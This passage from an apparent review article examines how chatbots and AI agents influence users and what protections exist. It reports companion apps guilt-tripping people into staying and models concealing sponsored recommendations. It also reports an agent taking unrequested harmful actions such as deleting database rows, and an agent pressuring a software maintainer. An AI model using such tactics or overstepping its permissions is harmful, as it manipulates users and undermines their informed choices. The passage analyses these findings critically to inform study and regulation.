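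Most of these people had not changed their minds about leaving. The team read about 250 of the conversations in which someone had written at least once more. In 75 per cent of them the person repeated that they were going, and in 43 per cent the person answered politely. One participant told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too." This is some evidence that people still extend ordinary courtesies to a machine, even though the politeness experiment with desktop computers failed to replicate. However, the study did not include a human companion for comparison.

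De Freitas and colleagues conclude that anger and curiosity drove the extra engagement. After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and interested in continuing for pleasure they had felt when they read the reply. The team then estimated how much of each reply's effect each feeling explained. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint and leaving. Curiosity explained some of the increase in messages, words and time after the "one more thing" reply. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain a detectable part of any increase.

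These estimates are weaker evidence than the effects in the table, because the experiment randomized the replies but not the feelings. People also rated their feelings from memory after the conversation. Someone who had spent two minutes arguing with Jessie might well remember being angrier at the start than they really were.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. But the increase in curiosity accounted for only 6 or 7 extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages per person. If the reply worked about as well as it had in the first experiment, reported curiosity explains less than a tenth of its effect. A social script may explain some of the rest. When someone says they have one more thing to say, people usually respond "What is it?", and they can ask this without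 being especially curious.

The second experiment also compared a 5-minute chat with a 15-minute one and found no difference in how well the reply worked, so the tactic evidently doesn't depend on long acquaintance. The result does not show how people would respond to a companion they have talked to every night for a year. They might be more attached to it or more tired of its pleas.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated it. The needy and arm-grabbing replies made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply did neither. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it works without people noticing it, but participants rated it as significantly more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they seem to have recognised the tactic and not minded it much.

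Together, the experiments show that these replies can have an effect, at least on people who have set aside time for a paid study and who said goodbye because a program instructed them to. They don't show harm, since losing a minute and a half is trivial. It would take months of observation to find out whether a lonely person loses sleep or friendships to an app that sends pleading replies every evening.

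### Advertising in chatbot conversations

Advertising also gives companies a commercial reason to have general-purpose chatbots influence their users. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promises that advertisements will not influence what the chatbot says, and that they will be labelled "sponsored" and shown separately from its answers. It matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements they have responded to before. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. The company said that during the test it would not show advertisements to people it believed to be under 18, or beside conversations about health or politics.

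ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and described ChatGPT as a place "where decisions take shape". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which covered 89 countries.

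Most of these advertisements appear below an answer. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announces a newer format that lets users click on an advertisement to start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that OpenAI will label these agents and keep them separate from the user's original chat. Advertisers can also let an AI tool adapt an advertisement's wording to the conversation. If Nadia asks for help with her sister's birthday, a florist's advertisement could mention birthdays, and clicking on it could open a chat with the florist's agent. The agent can answer her objections, as the chatbots in the persuasion experiments did, although she would know it was acting for the florist if she noticed the label.

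Google places some advertisements closer to the answer. It began testing them in May 2025 in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads, whether you like it or not* that Google announced their expansion to ten more countries in October 2026, including India, Canada and Nigeria. In the United States, they now also appear when people ask follow-up questions. According to a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, they can appear "directly within or alongside" AI-generated responses, in sections labelled "Sponsored". Google also writes that special offers from merchants will "naturally surface in the AI Mode response" while people compare products.

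Google has also changed its position on personal data. In March 2026 it showed no advertisements to people who had connected apps such as Gmail to AI Mode. It now says on its help page, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*, that summaries, excerpts and inferences from connected apps may help to select advertisements. It says the advertisements will not be "based directly" on someone's inbox or photo library, and that it does not personalise them by sensitive categories such as health or religion.

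Microsoft has shown advertisements in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the advertisements they see on its other services. Someone who chats about hiking, for example, might later see an advertisement for boots on Instagram.

An advertisement is meant to persuade, but placing a labelled one beside a chatbot's answer does not in itself make it manipulation. The announcements show that the companies have a motive to influence what users buy, but not that any company has trained its model to favour advertisers, for instance by rewarding it for clicks or purchases. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened.

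There is little public evidence of the effects of advertisements in AI systems, and most of it comes from the companies selling them. Google has said that people click on sponsored products in AI Mode about as often as on unsponsored ones. This might mean that the advertisements are relevant, or that people don't distinguish between the two. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is also ambiguous, because about half the people in Tang and colleagues' embedded-advertisement experiment overlooked the "Sponsored" link.

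In Digiday's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT ad format*, one advertising executive says the return on investment from advertising on ChatGPT "just hasn't been there for the most part". But Google has a strong reason to keep putting advertisements in its conversational answers, because they have been earning less than ordinary search results. Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%* quotes the company's chief business officer telling investors that lower earnings from AI Mode had made an impact, and that Google was now extending advertisements there to more users and queries.

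### Requests from AI agents

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Some ask for permission far more often than Nadia's planner does. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks before each such action unless the user has already allowed it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

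Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting a larger piece of work. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex.

The 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself show that users approve requests mindlessly. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. A programmer who reads every command and refuses only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 per cent, and one who approves everything without reading it would approve 100 per cent. Both would approve more often than Anthropic's actual users do. The approval rate depends mainly on how many requests deserve approval, so it can't distinguish a careful programmer from a careless one.

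Comparing prompts with plans doesn't solve the problem. People may reject a harmless plan because they would prefer to do the work another way, but they have no reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

A better test is whether people refuse requests that they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so the information available to it was enough to identify most of them as dangerous.

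The refusal rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if approving had become a habit. This is the best evidence of unthinking compliance in these observations, but it is not conclusive. The people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning, and some testers may have read the command without understanding it. They also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. Anthropic published the result in support of its own automated alternative, so other researchers have good reason to repeat the test.

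According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have either told the agent not to ask again about a type of command or used a mode that skips approval prompts. This may be reckless, but people who change a setting to avoid interruptions at least know that they will no longer review some requests.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Deleting rows from a working company's database would count as serious on the scale used. Of these observations, this one comes closest to showing harm from granting a machine's requests. However, a model graded the sessions, flagged sessions are not typical, and standing permissions may have let some of the actions through without a prompt.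 There is also no sign that the agent gained approval by manipulating anyone rather than by making a plain request.

Agents can also put pressure on people who never chose to use them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had pressed a real software maintainer to grant a request, and that the maintainer had refused.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. For about four months from November 2024, they used language models to write comments for r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a mark called a delta to commenters who change their view. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI-generated comments. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor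 and a trauma counsellor.

The team gave the models several sets of instructions. For some comments, another model first guessed the person's age, sex, politics and other characteristics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them. In a draft paper, the team claimed that the AI-written comments earned deltas three to six times as often as comments by people.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and asked the university to prevent publication. Other researchers condemned the lack of consent, and Reddit threatened legal action. The team had argued that the question was important enough to justify the method and that a person had checked each comment before it went online, but it then decided not to publish. Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the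 platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

If the draft's figures are right, the experiment showed an effect on unpaid readers who were arguing for their own reasons, which is rare in this field. But the comparison with human commenters was not randomised. People on the forum choose which posts to answer and may write only a line, whereas the researchers' system produced full replies that someone then checked. The people who posted had also asked for counterarguments, so they were probably easier to persuade than people who had not.

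The false identities make the result harder to interpret. A reader who changes her mind about sexual violence after hearing from a survivor is treating his experience as evidence, which is reasonable if he is a real person. But the researchers' system invented him, so she suffered process harm whatever view she ended up with. The experiment did not measure whether anyone was worse off afterwards.

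### From laboratory persuasion to influence at scale

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that people do use AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. They write that the harms from scams, fraud and blackmail that use AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. They also describe a general dilemma for governments, because evidence about risks appears slowly while the systems improve quickly. The report came out in February 2026, the month OpenAI started testing advertisements, so it could not cover most of the commercial expansion since then.

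Field evidence might be lacking because manipulation by AI is rare or because it is hard to see. Private conversations leave no public trace, and the companies that hold the records have little reason to publish unflattering ones. The audit of companion apps looked for manipulation attempts and found many.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, gives a reason to expect limited influence even if the attempts are common in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He accepts the laboratory results. He cites *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which conversations moved people's political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale and were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a fixed message. He also cites experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, where talking to a chatbot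 changed people's preferences between candidates more than video advertisements typically do.

In his view, getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The experiments avoid the problem of attention by paying people to talk to a chatbot. A campaign would have to get voters to start the conversation, stay in it and read long replies about a policy they may find dull.

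Simon mentions an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is worthwhile for a campaign, but persuasion still costs far more than the low cost of generating text might suggest. The effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded, which also supports Simon, because repeated contact would add to the cost.

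His argument is weaker for companies whose chatbots people already use. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and they open it without a campaign encouraging them to. Companion apps hold people's attention for long conversations. Someone who comes for a recipe has not agreed to discuss an election and might leave if the chatbot raised one. But attempts to influence which saucepan they buy, or how long they stay, fit easily into a conversation they have already started. Some advertisers report disappointing returns, which suggests that even this kind of influence is not automatic.

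The size of the average effect also matters less to a fraudster than to a political campaign. A campaign needs to sway a noticeable share of the electorate, but a fraudster who contacts a million people and persuades one in ten thousand has a hundred victims. A success rate that low would be too small to detect in most experiments.

Simon's argument is about persuasion, which he defines as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and which he distinguishes from manipulation by deception. Many of the requests in this field can succeed without either. Anthropic's testers could approve a dangerous command by pressing a button that they had pressed many times that day, without changing any of their beliefs. The difficulty of changing settled opinions offers little protection there, because these requests succeed when the person is not attentive enough.

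Companies are well placed to run tests that could resolve part of this dispute. Google, which already conducts experiments on its advertisements, could show sponsored recommendations to a random half of the people who ask AI Mode about a product, then compare what the two halves bought, what they paid and how many returned their purchases.

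## Protections: experiments, laws and developers' rules

Protections against manipulation by chatbots can remove the cue, prompt the person to think, reveal a hidden goal, or limit the harm. Researchers have mostly tested prompting thought and revealing goals, because these need only an on-screen notice or a short lesson. Laws and company rules focus more on the cues and the harm.

### Exposing tactics during the conversation

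*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that shows people a chatbot's hidden goal and tactics during the conversation. In the experiment, 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards harmful choices, such as high-risk financial decisions. Each person sent it at least seven messages.

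After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of these people saw a warning that it could be manipulative. A small tag under each manipulative reply then labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden goal it might serve. For instance, the message about Nadia's forgotten birthday greeting would be tagged "emotional", and clicking on it might show that the company was using guilt to get her contacts.

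Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and those with it moved 3.3 points. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear which part of the interface helped, since everyone who saw the tags had also read the notice. A plain warning might have had much of the same effect. Being told that the chatbot was manipulative may also have led participants to guess that the researchers wanted them to resist it. Few participants confronted it openly. About 40 per cent of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives.

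People who used the interface trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 in the other group. Their lower trust was justified, because the chatbot did have bad intentions. But the experiment had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people would also have rejected good advice that carried a tag. After the researchers explained the deception, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among people who had used the interface.

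The main obstacle to using such an interface outside the laboratory is that it relies on the chatbot to disclose its tactics. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it would use, and the interface took its tags from this plan. A dishonest company would not share such a plan. Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but the two people who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurately exposing tactics can protect people, but the team could not identify them accurately without the chatbot's cooperation.

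### Labels for AI and for advertising

An "AI" label could help if people mistake chatbots for humans, or if the word prompts them to think harder. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label on 1,500 adults in Britain, who each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Some saw no label, and others saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would take and the order to hide its aim.

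Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The label added almost no information, because at least 98 per cent of each group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Among people who saw the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

People who saw the instructions revealing the chatbot's goal also felt colder towards the chatbot, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Some of that disapproval seems fair, since the instructions told the chatbot to conceal its purpose. A campaign that was open about its purpose might get a milder reaction, but the experiment did not include one.

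In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this effect.

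A more specific label can change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning plus one about harm to relationships. Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and rate it as less objective. Neither banner significantly reduced people's belief that they had been in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship.

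The paper's title slightly overstates the second result. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right extend to about 0.2, so a small benefit is still possible. However, the best estimates are all below 0.1, compared with 0.25 for revealing a chatbot's instructions on a policy question. One possible reason is that the banners did not stop people from feeling understood, which may matter more than trust when people are discussing their own conduct.

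Advertising labels are meant to show who benefits from a recommendation. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a "Sponsored" link made people trust the chatbot less, but many overlooked it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had participants choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chatbot secretly promoted these books, 61.2 per cent of people picked one. When people were warned beforehand and each promoted book had a "Sponsored" label, 55.5 per cent did.

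That difference was not statistically significant, although the figures are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points. People may also have noticed the label and still chosen a sponsored book. That would have been a sensible choice, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as good as the others.

Users can also try to avoid sponsored recommendations themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request cut the rate of these recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The tests involved no human shoppers, and a person who doesn't suspect the chatbot may not think to make the request.

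### Warnings and lessons beforehand

Warning people before they talk to a chatbot is meant to make them think about what it says. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of 3,208 Americans that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. All the participants then talked to a chatbot set up to change their political views. Across two experiments, the warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 60). People who received no warning moved only about 8 points out of 100, so the reduction was a few points at most.

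In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. They would have found out from its first few arguments anyway. Most people seem not to consider that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them, which would also explain why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's "AI" label failed and their fuller disclosure worked.

The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, but this is weak evidence that people still heeded honest advice. Someone can report the same trust in AI as before and still give less weight to what a particular chatbot tells her. One of the experiments randomly assigned the chatbot to use facts or emotional appeals, and Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the warning's effect across strategies and topics. If the warning had made people more discerning, it should have weakened the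 emotional appeals more than the factual ones, so people may instead have discounted everything the chatbot said.

A longer lesson raises the same concern. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people act as a language model in training, predicting words and choosing the answers that human raters would prefer. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended a hotel.

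The lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent (confidence interval 4 to 65 per cent). Fewer people gave to the charity too, which is the wrong result if the aim is to protect them only from bad requests. Among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot without a cause. The lesson may have helped them distinguish between the two, but this comparison is between small groups of people who had already agreed to pay.

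### Warnings and pauses during the task

The most direct way to try to interrupt an unthinking response is to add friction, such as a pause or a compulsory question. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of friction in a study of 150 people, with 30 in each group. A chatbot helped them plan a trip and prepare a presentation, and at certain points it steered their choices with tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. In two groups, when a separate program detected a tactic, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and asked the user a question about it.

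| Protection | Chose what the chatbot was steering them towards |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| The same warning, with a compulsory written answer | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss did significantly better than no protection. The other warning required a written answer, but people could type a single word and continue. The result doesn't support the idea that forcing people to write something makes them safer. It also doesn't establish that a compulsory answer does harm, because the gap between the two kinds of warning could be anything from zero to about 20 percentage points.

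The warnings do not seem to have worked by making people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could click a flag on any message they found suspicious, and 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. The dog also barked about four times per person at replies in which the researchers had planned no manipulative tactic. False alarms might have made people wary of the chatbot's advice in general. Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted only the choices where the chatbot was steering people, so it is unknown whether the warnings also led people to reject honest recommendations.

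Neither task involved a permission box like Nadia's. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more prompts. A warning that appears rarely, when something is at stake, seems more promising than one that appears every time.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Suppose Nadia lives in Lyon and her chatbot writes, "Please allow access to your contacts. The numbers never leave your phone." In fact, the app uploads the numbers and the company sells them. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits this only if the case meets all the article's conditions.

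| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Nadia's case |
|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Met, because the company offers the chatbot in France |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Probably met, because the chatbot lies about where the numbers go |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Probably met, because she can't weigh a risk that the chatbot denies |
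| The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | Met if she would have refused had she known |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group | Doubtful if her friends get a few sales calls, but likely if fraudsters buy the numbers and empty their accounts |

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, first published in February 2025, are not binding but indicate how the Commission interprets these conditions. They apply the ban to systems that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if no one intended it. This matters for chatbots whose phrasing comes from what human raters liked. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as its severity, duration and reversibility and the number of people affected.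 They exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require deception or a hidden technique, so an open appeal could break it. The system must, however, materially distort behaviour and, again, cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Nadia's guilt about her sister is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. The provision would be more relevant if the company aimed the same request at young children, or at people in severe poverty with the promise of a loan.

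The Act's requirement of significant harm excludes much of what researchers study. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes, whereas they also count process harm. A chatbot that guilt-trips Nadia into setting a useful reminder has manipulated her by their definition, but the Act does not forbid it. It would also be hard to apply the ban to a companion app solely because it delays a goodbye by a minute and a half.

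Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller harms than the Act requires, partly because small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives one example, the erosion of public trust in information. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to groups, and scale is a factor in the guidelines, but it is uncertain how far regulators would add many trivial losses together.

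There is still a good argument for the high threshold. Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With penalties that large and no agreed definition of manipulation, a lower threshold could make companies afraid to run ordinary advertising or health campaigns. Other laws also cover some of the smaller cases. European consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm, and data protection law requires consent to be informed, so the lie to Nadia would probably be illegal even if Article 5 did not apply.

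In 2025 Italy's data protection authority used these older laws to impose a €5 million fine on the maker of Replika, a companion app that De Freitas and colleagues later tested, over its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks. The decision did not depend on whether the chatbot had manipulated anyone, so it offers little guidance on how Article 5 would apply.

### The duty to disclose an AI system

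Under Article 50(1) of the Act, companies that provide chatbots must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. By early October it had applied for only about two months, which left little time for investigations and fines.

Their experiment suggests that the duty will do little to reduce persuasion when people already know what they are talking to. It may do more when they don't know, as with the comments that University of Zurich researchers posted on Reddit under invented identities. People also have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine, whether or not knowing affects their opinions.

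Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a duty to disclose what a chatbot is trying to achieve. Their model is the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how. In Nadia's case, the company would have to state in the box that it wants her contacts in order to sell them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a dishonest company could lie again, so they argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

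### Developers' thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists capabilities that would call for extra safeguards if a model reached them. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to the list. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Because the threshold depends on the scale of the harm, a chatbot could use guilt and false urgency every day without reaching it.

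Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. In the company's own experiments, the model changed people's minds and got more of them to stake a small bonus. These findings are compatible, because staking a dollar is far from severe harm. But the experiments do not show how large an effect would have to be to reach the threshold.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, treated persuasion as one of the main risks and rated models on it from low to critical. The company removed the category in April 2025. It reasoned that persuasion did not fit the new criteria, which limit the framework to severe risks that are, among other things, measurable and either immediate or irreversible. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations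 of covert influence operations.

Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up gives this reasoning some support, since the changes of opinion mostly disappeared within months and so were not irreversible. But a payment to a fraudster is hard to undo, and the effects of a conversation repeated every week have no time to fade. The removal also means that the framework no longer commits OpenAI to assessing a model's persuasive power before release.

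### Rules for model behaviour and what models do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. These rules are meant to remove manipulative cues at the source, so that users do not have to notice them. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis.

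Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows them to influence people through evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. By its test, Claude is probably manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects them to be upset on finding out. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does but may not turn it against its users' interests, for example through false urgency.

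These documents describe what the companies want, but tests of their models have been less reassuring. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were among the five models in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, and the models did not differ significantly in how well they steered people. When the models were also instructed to hide what they were doing, they became less persuasive, with 40.7 per cent of people picking a sponsored book, but harder to detect, with fewer than 15 per cent noticing any bias. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, which ran on a newer OpenAI model, likewise argued for its assigned policy under instructions not to reveal that goal.

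It is debatable whether any of this broke the rules. OpenAI's wording concerns an agenda of the assistant's own, but this agenda belonged to the researchers, who were in the position of a business using the model. A business may legitimately ask a chatbot to recommend its products, and recommending a randomly chosen book is hardly against the reader's interests. Concealing the sales pitch is harder to defend, particularly under Anthropic's test, because sales of the chosen books fell by about 5 percentage points once people learned what the chatbot had been doing.

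Models can also behave manipulatively without such instructions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a 2025 test in which roughly half of conversations across 14 models contained manipulative patterns. Its definition of these patterns is broad, including flattery and favouritism towards a brand, and its prompts were designed to provoke them. Gemini 3 Pro rarely used manipulative cues when Google DeepMind told it to help simulated users decide. The two tests used different models and lists of tactics, so comparing them can't show whether behaviour has improved.
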